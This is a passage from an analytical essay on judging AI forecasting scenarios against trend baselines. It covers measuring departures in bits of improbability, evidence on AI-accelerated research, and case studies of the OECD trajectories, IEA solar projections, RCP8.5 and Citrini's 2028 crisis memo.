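Revenue measures use better, because customers who use AI more usually pay more, but much of the evidence is weak. OpenAI's finance chief said its annualized revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, up from $6 billion in 2024 (Sherwood News, *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*, 2026). Axios relied on unnamed sources for the latest figure in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026), and Reuters relied on a single source for *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). Annualized revenue is usually one recent month multiplied by twelve, and nobody audits it. In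 late October 2026, Anthropic published the prospectus for its stock-market listing. Such documents contain audited accounts, so an author should prefer the prospectus where it disagrees with the reported annualized figures.

If the two reports are roughly right, the companies together earn about $135 billion a year. If that revenue tripled every year, the rate Epoch AI gives, it would overtake the four big spenders' capital expenditure around the start of 2030, at about $4.5 trillion a year. The loop would then pay for itself, but only if customers were spending the equivalent of more than a tenth of American GDP on two companies' AI products. Revenue can't stay on trend that long unless AI does a large part of the economy's work.

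In the shorter run, a shortage of compute may hold revenue back. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* describes how Anthropic made subscribers use up their allowances faster at busy hours, and how OpenAI began to close its video service while use of its coding assistant surged. Revenue therefore understated demand. However, Evans, in *Ways to think about token pricing*, attributes the surge of early 2026 almost entirely to software development, which he considers a fairly small market. That growth may not carry over to other uses.

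### "AI as Normal Technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* gives the best-known reason to expect adoption to lag behind capability. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, and separates inventing methods, developing products and spreading those products through society. Narayanan's slides of the same title illustrate the stages with large language models, then AI code editors, then people who use those editors to make simple apps. A benchmark measures progress at the first stage. It provides little evidence about whether a hospital or a court can use the result, since both have to change their procedures, satisfy regulators and find out who is liable for mistakes. Where errors are dangerous, Narayanan and Kapoor expect use to trail capability by decades.

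Epoch AI's test of six models on its own staff's work supports part of this. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that lead its capabilities index. An Epoch AI essay on multi-decade timelines also starts from economic effects. It finds that the obvious extrapolations put full automation of remote work about a decade away, and predicts that even those trends will slow.

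*AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that gradual effects wouldn't make AI a normal technology, because a transformation that starts slowly can still be unlike anything that came before. This is a fair criticism of the label, but it doesn't refute the forecast of slow adoption. Epoch AI's 2030 study challenges that forecast, arguing that AI products have spread faster than almost any earlier technology and that companies have strong reasons to use them. But it also mentions that online sales took about a decade to match what companies had invested in information technology in 1999.

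The speed of adoption probably depends on who is adopting. Programmers took up AI quickly because they can test its output in minutes, and a mistake usually does little harm. An AI company that uses its own models for research does not have to wait for regulators or retrain an industry. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore strong for medicine and law, but much weaker for AI companies, where scenarios of rapid progress usually begin.

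### Opposite scenarios from the same year

A scenario set at the end of 2029 could start from either the capability trend or the adoption trend. If METR's horizons kept doubling every 130.8 days, they would by then have passed eleven work years. If the Census figure kept rising at its recent pace, it would be a little over 40 percent. A scenario where AI agents handle most routine office work follows the capability trend, but its author has to explain why so many firms changed so quickly. A scenario where offices look much as they do now follows the adoption trend, but its author has to explain why firms don't use such capable models, or why the models can't do what their horizons suggest.

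Revenue can help decide between the two scenarios, because it depends on what models can do and on who uses them. If revenue were still tripling in 2028, firms that already use AI would probably be giving it much more of their work, and the Census figure would not capture that. Slower growth would favour the scenario in which offices are unchanged.

A joint baseline has to include a bend, and the author should say what causes it. One possible rule is to continue the 77 percent growth in capital spending through 2027, then let it grow 25 percent a year, close to what the companies might finance without heavy borrowing. If power per dollar keeps improving 1.3-fold a year, annual growth in the compute they buy would fall from 2.3-fold to about 1.6-fold. That is a little over half the old rate on a logarithmic scale, and under Whitfill and colleagues' model, AI would reach the work-year horizon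 in early 2029. Someone who thinks investors will pay for another year at 77 percent can change that one number and recalculate the compute and capability figures.

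## Counting departures and judging what each one costs

An author can compare a scenario with a joint baseline year by year and count the points where the scenario departs from it. The count depends on what is treated as a single departure, so one careful reader can find one departure in a story where another finds six.

### One cause or six bent series

Suppose AI systems become good enough at research to speed up the development of their successors. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) diagrams this process. Better algorithms make AI models more capable, and more capable models help find better algorithms. More capable models also earn more money, which pays for data, for chips to train models and for chips to run experiments. The process could therefore push algorithms, capability, revenue, training compute, experimental compute and data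 above their trends. That is six departures if we count each series that leaves its trend, but only one if we count causes.

Counting causes is fairer than counting the series that depart from trend. An author who works out how faster research would affect revenue and chip purchases will list more departures than one who forgets those effects, despite having done the better job. Lebow compares history to a spring mattress, in which cutting one spring shifts the others, and objects to "surgical" counterfactuals that change one thing and hold everything else constant. If AI research triples in speed in a scenario and revenue stays exactly on trend, the author has to explain why revenue did not respond.

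But the single count should cover only consequences that follow from links already in the baseline. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which add to economic output. The research loop needs only narrow capabilities. AI could get much better at optimising code, where a computer can check the result, while the rest of the economy hardly changes. A scenario that moves from faster AI research to a boom in GDP therefore contains at least two departures, the loop itself and the claim that its gains carry over to work that is hard to check.

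### Treaties, thefts and laws

Some departures start outside any measured series, as when a government signs a treaty, a spy steals the weights of an AI model (the numbers that training produces), or a legislature passes a law. Historians rely heavily on events like these. Lebow notes that assassinations, illness, undelivered messages and changed travel plans are the most believable turning points, even though they are mostly random and no theory of politics covers them.

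The author can use the rate of similar events instead of a trend. If a class of event happens $\lambda$ times a year on average, the chance of at least one in $t$ years is $1 - e^{-\lambda t}$. A kind of theft that happens once a decade has a 39 percent chance of happening at least once in five years, but a chance of less than 1 percent in any particular month. Unless the plot depends on the month, the author should consider only the chance of a theft by the time the story needs it. Lebow similarly asks historians to say whether a change is supposed to lead to one specific world, any world with some feature, or simply a world other than the actual one.

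A few kinds of event happen often enough to form a series. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. One more cancellation is therefore part of the baseline, and a scenario with none for five years would depart from it. A national ban on new data centres would also be a departure, and the number of local refusals is little evidence of how likely it is.

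Whether a new law counts as a departure depends on the rule behind the baseline, as in the American budget. If the baseline assumes current law, every new law is a departure, including one that everybody expects to pass.

### Adding up probabilities instead

Even a careful count of departures can mislead. Suppose that in one scenario investors cut spending on data centres, a struggling AI company then sells itself to a rival, and the government takes a stake in the merged firm. If the first step has a probability of 50 percent, the second 50 percent given the first, and the third 10 percent given the other two, the probability of all three is 2.5 percent. Another scenario has a single departure, a discovery that makes training a hundred times cheaper, with a probability of 1 percent. By the count, the second scenario is closer to the baseline, but the first is two and a half times as likely.

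A better measure adds up the improbability of each step:

$\text{cost} = -\sum_i \log_2 P(D_i \mid D_1, \dots, D_{i-1})$

$D_i$ is the $i$-th departure, and the bar means that its probability takes the earlier departures as given. The unit is the bit, and each extra bit halves the probability. The merger story comes to $1 + 1 + 3.3 = 5.3$ bits, and the discovery comes to 6.6. A critic can also use the sum to decide where to look, because the government's stake accounts for more than half of the merger story's total.

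It matters that the probabilities are conditional. In ordinary times, the government might have only a 2 percent chance of taking a stake in an AI company, and using that figure would raise the total by more than two bits. Conditional probabilities also settle most of the argument over whether to count causes or bent series. Once AI has sped up research, a rise in revenue is very likely and adds almost nothing to the total, so listing six bent series gives about the same total as listing the one cause behind them.

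For a measured series, the author can convert the size of a departure into a probability. If errors follow a bell curve, a departure of 2 or more standard deviations in one direction has a probability of about 2 percent, or 5.5 bits of improbability. An author who uses that figure should not add more bits for the cause of the departure, since this would count the same improbability twice.

Forecasters are another source of probabilities. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR study from August 2025 in which the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that the growth rate of effective compute (training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster gave 8 percent. The departure therefore costs 2.3 bits by the expert estimate and 3.6 bits by the superforecaster estimate. Such gaps are tolerable because an error of a factor of two in a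 probability changes the cost by only one bit, which rarely matters when scenarios are several bits apart.

A more serious problem is that reading a story makes it seem more likely. Lebow describes experiments in which he and Philip Tetlock asked foreign-policy experts how inevitable the course of the Cuban missile crisis had been. Experts who first read about three points at which it could have gone differently thought it less inevitable, and those who also read arguments for those alternatives thought it even less so. In another study, people who read invented accounts of what might happen to patients after therapy rated those outcomes as more likely than other people did, even when they knew the accounts were made up. Authors who have spent months on a scenario are therefore badly placed to judge how likely it is. They would get better estimates by asking outsiders about each step before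 showing them the whole scenario.

### Staying on trend has a price too

A scenario with no departures can still be improbable. Suppose a baseline contains ten trends, each with a 5 percent chance of breaking in any year, independently of the others. The chance that all ten survive five years is $0.95^{50}$, or about 8 percent, a surprisal of 3.7 bits. The most likely number of broken trends is two. As with the weighted coin, an author who wants a typical future should include a break or two.

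A break therefore adds fewer bits than it first appears to. In this example, each trend has a 23 percent chance of breaking within five years. Breaking it counts as 2.1 bits and keeping it counts as 0.4, so the break adds 1.8 bits after rounding. When a trend will probably break, keeping it counts as more bits than breaking it. Suppose an author gives the 77 percent growth in the big four companies' capital spending a 20 percent chance of lasting through 2029. Keeping that growth then counts as 2.3 bits, and letting it slow counts as 0.3.

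Correlation between trends changes these figures. If all ten trends depended on one common cause with a 5 percent chance of failing each year, the chance that they all continue for five years would be 77 percent instead of 8 percent. If about half of each trend's risk came from a common cause and half from causes of its own, the chance would be about 25 percent. The average number of broken trends is about the same in all three cases, but correlation makes it more likely that either none break or many break together. AI trends are partly correlated because revenue, chip purchases and capability reinforce one another. A scenario in which investment collapses and all the other trends continue is therefore less likely than it would be if the trends were independent.

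### Does AI research speed itself up?

Historians accept plausible changes more readily than miracles because they can see how a plausible change would have come about. Similarly, a break in a trend is easier to assess if a known process could cause it and somebody has measured how strong that process is, because a critic can then dispute the measurement. A bare statement that growth doubles in 2028 gives a critic nothing to examine. AI-driven research is a good test of this difference because many scenarios of rapid progress, including *AI 2027*, depend on it.

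The theoretical case for a software intelligence explosion is strong enough to take seriously. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, model what happens once AI systems can do all AI research. The result depends on how much progress speeds up at first, how fast new ideas get harder to find, how far software is from its ultimate limits, and how much effort is wasted when many researchers work in parallel. In a summary for Forethought, which published the paper, they put the probability at about 60 percent that better software alone would produce more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and at about 20 percent that it would produce more than ten. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and do not put much faith in its specific numbers.

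These probabilities assume that AI can already do the research. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 percent chance that by the end of 2028 there would be an AI system able to build its own successor. If this is the starting point of Davidson and Houlden's model, the chance of getting there and then fitting more than ten years of progress into one is $0.6 \times 0.2$, which is 12 percent, or 3.1 bits. A sceptic who gives the first step only a 20 percent chance gets 4 percent, or 4.6 bits. Both estimates make the same assumption about what happens after automation, so they differ only in the probability that it arrives by the end of 2028.

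Cunningham and colleagues take a more empirical approach. METR, where two of these economists work, wants to forecast capabilities in order to assess risk, and so wants to know whether to expect an acceleration. The economists ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and chips stopped growing. In their model this happens if

$\frac{g_A}{g_R} \cdot \varepsilon_{R,C} \cdot \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$

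Here $g_A$ is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, and $g_R$ is the growth rate of research effort, which combines staff and the computing power used for research. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort both triple every year, so the ratio of the growth rates is 1. They measure capability with Epoch AI's index, and $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ is about 6.5, so algorithms have to become about 15 percent more efficient to add one point. The percentage by which one more point raises research effort, $\varepsilon_{R,C}$, is unknown. If it is at least 15 percent, each point raises research effort enough to add another.

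To estimate it, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. In early 2025 there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. In 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, a figure Cunningham and colleagues think is probably too high. Even if it is right, a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, which is below the threshold.

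The gap between 9 and 15 percent makes the conclusion look more secure than it is. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, counting all stages of training. If research effort still triples, that figure lowers the threshold to about 7 percent, and the loop would already sustain itself. But research effort has probably been growing faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The 9 percent is also an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the return to each point is rising.

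A loop that is too weak to sustain itself can still break a trend. At 9 percent a point, an improvement in algorithms leads to a second improvement 0.56 times as large, then a third 0.32 times as large, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 times the original. If productivity really doubled instead of quadrupling, the total is about 1.4 times. So the loop could roughly double the speed of progress for as long as staff and computing power keep growing, without any explosion. METR's estimate that progress inside Anthropic has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 falls between 1.4 and 2.3, although the match is loose because the loop takes time to have its full effect.

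The gains may also run out. If training requires two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one of them, then even eliminating that process's computing would only double training efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare AI agents to a robot that helps with the apple harvest by picking the low-hanging fruit, because so far the agents have mostly made the easiest improvements.

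METR tested this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, 82 improvements had made training 33 times as fast, and people needed about 16 hours of work for each further 1 percent gain. Six AI models, each with up to $10,000 to spend, then tried to improve an already well-optimised version but made only small contributions. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 (a report on a model's abilities and risks), Anthropic also concluded that the model was not close to replacing the company's researchers and did not cross Anthropic's threshold for dramatic AI-driven acceleration.

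Lebow's example of the Spanish Armada shows why it matters whether a departure's effect would last. Colin Martin and Geoffrey Parker argue that the Spanish could quite easily have landed in 1588, and that England would then have fallen. But they also think that Philip III, a weaker king than his father, would soon have lost it. A scenario in which England stays Spanish therefore requires further departures. Similarly, a scenario in which AI speeds up research in 2027 and progress is still accelerating in 2030 needs a reason why compute, data or the hard parts of the problem didn't slow that progress.

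Based on evidence from late 2026, a rough doubling of the speed of AI research is a small departure, and a baseline drawn from internal company data may already include it. Self-sustaining acceleration is a larger one, because it needs a stronger feedback loop than Cunningham and colleagues measured. The forecasts that gave a tripling by 2029 an 8 or 20 percent chance are probably too low now, since they predate METR's estimate.

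An author can still include a break that has no known mechanism. Somebody who predicted in 2022 that Epoch AI's index would speed up in 2024 could not have pointed to reasoning models, which did not exist yet. But without a mechanism, the author has no grounds for choosing a particular date or size. A sensible way to judge how unlikely such a break is would be to check how often comparable series break by that much over a similar period. AI Impacts found a jump of more than ten years' progress in 20 of the 38 trends it studied, though it had picked trends that were likely to contain one.

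### Does the method favour the status quo?

Herman Kahn might have objected to all this. In a text on the Hudson Institute's website, he argues that scenarios are one of the best tools against "carry-over" thinking, the habit of expecting the future to resemble the present even when everyone knows it can't. Kahn thought a scenario should start from a reasonable version of the present and its decision-makers should behave believably. But he warned analysts not to restrict themselves to the most probable events, because many real sequences of events seem plausible only because they happened, and he wrote that a man who knew no history "might not believe any."

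Lebow has a similar complaint about the rules that other scholars proposed for counterfactuals. James Fearon wanted to consider only causes that are close to their effects and likely to produce the intended result and little else. Lebow thinks this would exclude most of the interesting cases, and quotes Steven Weber's objection that it favors the "easy and comfortable task" of varying what existing theories already cover. Lebow also thinks that calculating probabilities creates a conservative bias. Any specific chain of events is very unlikely, which can make the present look inevitable when it was only one of many unlikely outcomes.

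The method allows departures and measures how improbable they are. A scenario that totals 5.3 bits has a probability of 2.5 percent, far higher than the chance of a house fire in a given year, and people insure their houses against fire. If the events it describes would be disastrous, a government has good reason to plan for it. The method also does not favour the present if the author applies it to every scenario, since a future in which ten trends all continue totals 3.7 bits. Every added detail raises the total, so a reader should compare only scenarios with a similar level of detail.

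Judging departures by their probability answers Kahn better than it answers Weber, because people can estimate familiar events more easily than new ones. If an author gives every unprecedented event a probability close to zero, the method will still favour the status quo. Setting aside some probability for breaks of unknown origin helps, but nobody knows how much to set aside.

### Four paths from one trend

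Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) built four scenarios this way for the OECD in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*. They started from METR's 2025 time horizons for software tasks, when the best model had a horizon of 137 minutes and the doubling time was seven months. Each scenario continues this trend with a different rule. The table applies the rules for 56 months, from late 2025 to mid-2030. It gives horizons in hours because the days in the OECD paper appear to be 24-hour days.

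| Scenario | Rule | Doublings by mid-2030 | Horizon in mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | levels off at twice the 2025 horizon | 1 | 4.6 hours |
| Progress slows | each doubling takes 30 percent longer | 4.7 | 58 hours |
| Progress continues | a doubling every seven months | 8 | 580 hours |
| Progress accelerates | each doubling takes 10 percent less time | 15.3 | 90,000 hours |

Since only the rule changes, a reader can see exactly how far each scenario departs from the others. Smaller variants change one ability at a time. In "Forgetful AI", AI models improve quickly but remain poor at learning and remembering. Hobbs and colleagues properly trace the consequences by also lowering the models' ratings for social interaction and problem solving, because both depend on memory. One cause therefore moves three series off trend.

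They did not give the scenarios probabilities because they judged that the evidence could not rule any of them out. With the wide error band from older technologies, all four do fall within about two typical errors of the trend. The experts they consulted expected roughly "slows" or "continues", but all considered a wide range of scenarios plausible.

The paths give much less information about causes. "Progress stalls" could happen because larger models stop improving, because investors leave, or because governments restrict development. These stories would have different probabilities, and the probability of the path is their sum over all the stories that lead to it. Hobbs and colleagues describe the 10 percent in "accelerates" as "relatively arbitrary". They calculate that the same outcome would arrive in 2027 with 30 percent and in 2034 with 3 percent. They mention AI coding assistants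 as a possible cause but do not base the figure on any measurement of the assistants' effect, so the acceleration is closer to a break without a mechanism. One way to estimate the figure would be to use the loop that Cunningham and colleagues describe.

The paper's information ends in October 2025, and its starting point is now out of date. Under all four rules, the horizon would have doubled about once by March 2026, to 4.6 hours. METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more that month. METR had changed its tasks, but that explains only part of the difference, because doubling GPT-5's horizon on the new tasks gives about 7 hours. "Progress stalls" now describes a steep fall in capability, which Hobbs and colleagues did not intend.

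The OECD calls its four scenarios a baseline for analysing future developments, and the British Government Office for Science hopes that its own set, *AI Scenarios 2030*, will serve as a shared baseline across government. Both use the word to mean a common starting point for discussion, and neither set gives officials a single line from which to measure departures. Officials who want one from the OECD's set could use the "continues" scenario, but they should first restart it from the time horizon of 16 hours in March 2026. With the same seven-month doubling time, the horizon in mid-2030 would then be about 2,500 hours instead of 580.

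## How a reader can find trend breaks that a scenario does not state

Authors rarely list where their scenarios depart from trend, so a reader who wants to judge how likely those departures are has to find them first. Unstated breaks, where the story depends on a trend change that the author never mentions, are the hardest to find. A reader can find many of them with the eight tests below, which require the scenario's text and appendices, a calculator and a baseline for the main series.

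### Three tests with a calculator

A reader can start by listing every dated quantity in the scenario, with the latest real value beside each one. Vague words should also be turned into numbers or dates. "Most firms" means more than 50 percent, and "by then" usually refers to a date a few paragraphs earlier.

Next, compute how fast each quantity grows. If it goes from $y_1$ to $y_2$ in $t$ months, its doubling time is

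$D = \frac{t}{\log_2(y_2/y_1)}$

Suppose an AI company in a scenario has annual revenue of $70 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2028. Its revenue has risen about 14-fold in 24 months, which is 3.8 doublings, or one every 6.3 months.

Then compare that rate with the past rate and its error band, using the formula given earlier. OpenAI's revenue more than tripled between 2024 and 2025, doubling roughly every 7 months. The imaginary company's revenue grows only slightly faster, well inside any error band that two or three years of data could support. A change that sounds smaller can be a larger break from trend. A three-point rise in American unemployment within a year sounds mild next to a trillion dollars, but it has happened only in severe recessions.

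### The curve and the measure

A story gives only a few points on a trend, and the author may have taken them from a formula, which is usually in an appendix, a spreadsheet or the published code. A reader who finds the formula can change one parameter and see whether the ending changes. If the ending moves by several years, the author needs to justify that parameter more than any event in the story.

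The fifth test is whether each measure keeps its definition. A scenario might have AI writing 80 percent of a company's code in one year and doing 80 percent of its engineering in the next. Those are different quantities, because engineers also decide what to build and find out why it fails. The definition also changes when an author switches from measuring at a 50 percent success rate to measuring at 80 percent, or from public models to unreleased ones.

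### Resources, frictions and trends that stop

The next test is whether there is enough money, power and labour for the events described. The imaginary company passed the growth test, but its customers have to pay it $1 trillion a year. If a worker costs an employer about $100,000 a year, that would cover ten million workers. The customers must either cut that much from their payrolls or produce much more, and the rest of the scenario should show one or the other.

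A reader can check frictions by listing, for each event, who would have to agree to it and how long they usually take. American states regulate insurance separately, so a scenario in which AI agents settle claims across the country by 2027 needs some fifty regulators to approve or tolerate it. Purchasing departments, courts, unions and voters belong on the list too.

The last test starts from the baseline instead of the text. The reader looks in the scenario's final year for every series that is growing now, and looks for a cause if any of them has stopped growing or disappeared. This test is easy to forget because nothing in the story draws attention to a change that the author left out.

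| Test | Catches | Misses | Typical false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| List dated quantities | dates and figures that contradict each other | scenarios that avoid numbers | a figure in an invented headline that nothing depends on |
| Compute growth rates | steep rises behind ordinary-looking numbers | a rise and fall between two dates | fast growth from a tiny base |
| Compare with the past rate and band | growth outside normal error | many small departures in the same direction | an old baseline that the data have already left |
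| Find the curve | endings that depend on one parameter | stories that do not follow their own model | a curve that becomes infinite only after the story ends |
| Check the measure | progress that comes from a new definition | a measure whose definition stays fixed while its meaning drifts | an official revision that the author followed openly |
| Add up money, power and people | growth that nobody could pay for or supply | shortages that the reader did not think of | a shortage that companies can build their way around |
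| List missing frictions | adoption at the speed of a software update | obstacles that appear but never slow anything | a company using its own product |
| List stopped trends | slowdowns without a cause | series missing from the reader's baseline | a series near its ceiling, such as a benchmark score of 98 percent |

An unstated break does not refute a scenario, since the author may have had a good reason for it and not written it down. The reader can write a sentence giving the most likely cause, estimate its probability, convert that probability to bits, and add the result to the total.

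### Solar power that stopped growing on paper

Energy scenarios have a longer record than AI scenarios, and they contain unstated breaks in both directions. The International Energy Agency (IEA) publishes a World Energy Outlook every year. According to the solar trade journal pv magazine (2015), the central scenario in the 2015 edition had the world adding 144 gigawatts (GW) of renewable power a year through 2040, although it had already added 130 GW in 2014. For solar alone, pv magazine's *Energy Watch Group releases PV graphics* reported that the Energy Watch Group, a critic of the IEA, found that projected yearly additions would stay below their 2013 level until at least 2035.

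The world installed a little under 40 GW of solar capacity in 2013. In 2020, despite the pandemic, it installed about 135 GW, according to PV Tech, another trade journal. Additions had grown by about 20 percent a year.

Later editions repeated the pattern at a higher level. In 2018 the central scenario had yearly additions declining steadily to 90 GW in 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). Auke Hoekstra, a Dutch researcher, plotted the successive projections in a graph that became famous among energy analysts. According to Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, the graph shows that each year the IEA raised its starting point to match the new data, then held additions constant from there. This is the constant-increments rule, applied to total capacity while the increments were growing. A reader could have found the problem in any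 single edition by looking either for the curve or for trends that stop without a cause.

The IEA answered that it does not forecast the future and only offers a way to explore possible ones. pv magazine's *IEA World Energy Outlook* (2018), which reported this, replied that policymakers would use the Outlook to shape their energy plans anyway. Some slowdown was defensible, because the IEA's central scenario followed the policies that governments had announced, much as the Congressional Budget Office follows current law, and support for solar can expire. But that doesn't explain why edition after edition showed growth ending at about the level it had just reached. An author who is only exploring a possible future should still give readers a cause for a break in a trend.

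Other forecasters also underestimated solar growth. In 2019 Wood Mackenzie expected yearly installations to peak at 120 to 125 GW through 2024, and BloombergNEF's highest forecast for 2021 was 157 GW. PV Tech reports that by 2021 BloombergNEF's lowest forecast for that year was 160 GW. *IEA's World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development* (pv magazine, 2025), which reviewed the editions since 1993, found that the IEA's more optimistic scenarios were too low as well. A reader who compares a scenario only with other scenarios will not notice an assumption that most forecasters share.

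TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035* reports that additions in the 2025 edition's two scenarios average 540 to 650 GW a year up to 2035. The world installed between 550 and 600 GW in 2024, so the newest projection is nearly flat again. It may be right this time, since solar cannot grow at 20 percent a year forever, but the record of earlier projections is a reason to ask what would make annual additions level off.

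### Coal that kept growing on paper

RCP8.5 is one of four standard pathways that climate researchers used for future greenhouse gases, and is named for its extra heating in 2100, 8.5 watts per square metre. *The high-emissions 'RCP8.5' global warming scenario* (Hausfather 2019) explained that a sizeable portion of recent studies of climate impacts relied on it, and that people often called it "business as usual". The scenario assumed no particular effort to cut emissions, as that name suggests, but it also assumed that coal use would grow about fivefold by 2100.

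If coal use grows fivefold over ninety years, it grows by less than 2 percent a year, which looks harmless. World coal use had grown by about 4 percent a year in the 2000s while China industrialised, so the assumption was reasonable when researchers drew up the pathway around 2010. But coal use hardly grew for several years after 2013. The growth in the pathway had become a break from the recent trend, and people still called it business as usual.

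Hausfather and Peters (2020), in *Emissions*, asked their colleagues to "stop using the worst-case scenario" as the most likely outcome, arguing that more realistic baselines would make for better policy. The climate scientist Michael Mann (2020) disagreed in *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, where he set Hausfather's figure of about 3°C of warming against the 3 to 5°C that people usually cite from past projections. Other researchers defended RCP8.5, the worst-case scenario, because total emissions up to then had stayed close to it, although newer pathways with lower emissions fitted the near-term totals better. Gavin Schmidt (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, was happy to drop the "business as usual" label but thought that doing so was "just not very substantive".

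A label changes how readers understand a study, though Schmidt is right that it doesn't change the climate. If a study finds that a city will flood under RCP8.5, an engineer can use the finding to design a wall that survives the worst case. But a reader who believes RCP8.5 is the default will take the flood as the expected outcome.

The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2021) notes that RCP8.5's designers developed it as a high-emissions scenario, and that the "business as usual" label came from later use. A break that the designers declared can therefore go unstated when other people cite the scenario, and a reader can find it by comparing the popular label with the original documents. The reader also has to look for different things in the solar and coal cases, because the IEA left out solar growth that was already happening, while users of RCP8.5 kept in coal growth that had paused.

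### Citrini's crisis of 2028

On 22 February 2026 Citrini Research, an investment research firm, published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, written as a memo from June 2028. The market fell that week, and Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the memo, which it described as fiction, was part of the reason. Citrini Research had called it "a scenario, not a prediction".

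In the memo, AI agents get better, and companies lay off office workers and spend part of the savings on more AI. The laid-off workers spend less, so sales fall at some companies, which buy still more AI to protect their profits. By June 2028 unemployment is 10.2 percent, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has fallen 38 percent from a peak near 8,000 in October 2026. The table compares some of the memo's figures with past rates.

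| Series | In the memo | Earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | up nearly 6 points in 28 months | up 5.6 points in 29 months, 2007–2009 |
| S&P 500 | down 38 percent in 20 months | down 57 percent in 17 months, 2007–2009 |
| Workers' share of GDP | down 2.5 points a year, 2024–2028 | down 0.16 points a year, 1974–2024 |
| AI use by the median American | up tenfold in about three months | no official series |
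| Capital spending by the big data-centre companies | $150–200 billion a quarter | up 77 percent a year |

The two figures that made the headlines are the least unusual. Unemployment rises about as fast as it did in the 2008 financial crisis, and shares fall more slowly than they did then. Comparing the memo with past data does reveal an error. The memo gives 487,000 weekly claims for unemployment benefits as the highest number since April 2020, but real claims stayed well above that for the rest of 2020.

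In Citrini (2026), the workers' share of GDP falls about sixteen times as fast as before. The memo states that this is the sharpest decline on record, and the layoffs explain it. The memo also has federal revenue 12 percent below the official baseline. ITIF, a think tank in Washington, calculated that the share would have to drop from 57 to about 52 percent in a single year before revenue stopped growing. Revenue would then be the previous year's $4.7 trillion instead of the expected $4.9 trillion, a shortfall of about 4 percent. On these rounded figures, the memo's ten-point drop would explain about 8 of the 12 percent, and a recession could explain the rest, so the revenue figure is consistent with the scenario.

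The scenario also includes public reaction, with Congress arguing over two bills and protesters blockading the offices of Anthropic and OpenAI for three weeks. Citrini presents the government's slow response as part of the problem, so a reader can disagree with it.

The most important unstated break concerns spending. Citrini Research gives the example of a company that used to spend $100 million a year on staff and $5 million on AI, and now spends $70 million and $20 million. Of the $30 million its workers have lost, $15 million has gone to AI suppliers and the company has saved the rest. Total demand falls only if the suppliers, the company and its owners spend less of that $30 million than the workers would have. Citrini Research's joke that machines spend nothing on discretionary goods leaves out spending by the people who own the machines.

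Economists challenged this point. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports the argument of Frank Flight, a strategist at the trading firm Citadel Securities, that the crisis could happen only if income from work collapsed while the owners of capital spent none of their gains. Lower costs normally mean lower prices and higher real incomes. The economist Paul Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, accepted that AI might disrupt many businesses, but could not think of a case where such disruption had caused an economic crisis. The boom of the 1990s caused a recession when it ended. He thought the memo could be right only if the losers had so much debt that they had to cut their spending by more than the winners raised theirs, and he saw no evidence of that.

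Debt is a large part of the memo. Software companies default on private loans, and laid-off professionals struggle with mortgages in a market worth $13 trillion. Citrini therefore states the mechanism that Krugman asks for, but only a claim about its size could answer him. The memo's arithmetic is thin. In its scenario, a 2 percent fall in white-collar jobs cuts discretionary spending by 3 to 4 percent. White-collar workers account for about 75 percent of that spending in the memo, so even if those who lost their jobs stopped all discretionary spending, the direct loss would be 1.5 percent. The rest has to come from job losses among the highest earners, or from people who still have jobs and start saving. Citrini mentions both but gives no figure for either.

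The memo also contains an unstated break in the trend of spending on compute. Its figure of $150 billion to $200 billion a quarter is about what the four largest companies planned to spend in 2026. On trend, they would spend about $320 billion a quarter in 2027. So in the memo AI use grows rapidly while spending on data centres has stopped growing, yet Citrini Research presents this as the boom continuing. It partly explains the difference by saying that smaller models run on phones and laptops. Flight argued that replacing white-collar work would take orders of magnitude more computing than people use now, and that the cost of computing would rise until some workers were cheaper than AI.

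Citrini Research writes that friction "was going to zero", meaning the impatience and habit that keep customers loyal. Its scenario also removes other frictions without saying so. Shopping agents start paying in stablecoins, which are digital tokens tied to the dollar, and by early 2027 enough shops accept them to hurt Mastercard. Nobody in the scenario worries about fraud, refunds or who is liable when an agent buys the wrong thing.

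Flight cited data from early 2026 showing that job postings for software engineers were up 11 percent on the year and that daily use of AI at work was "unexpectedly stable". This is good evidence that a collapse was not already under way, but much weaker evidence about 2027, and Citrini had written that the feedback loops "have not begun". A better defence of the memo is the Engels' pause, the decades around 1800 when British output per person grew while wages stagnated. Robert Allen, the economist who named it, thinks that Britain and the United States have been in another since the early 1970s. This supports a long period in which owners get most of the gains, but not a crash within two years.

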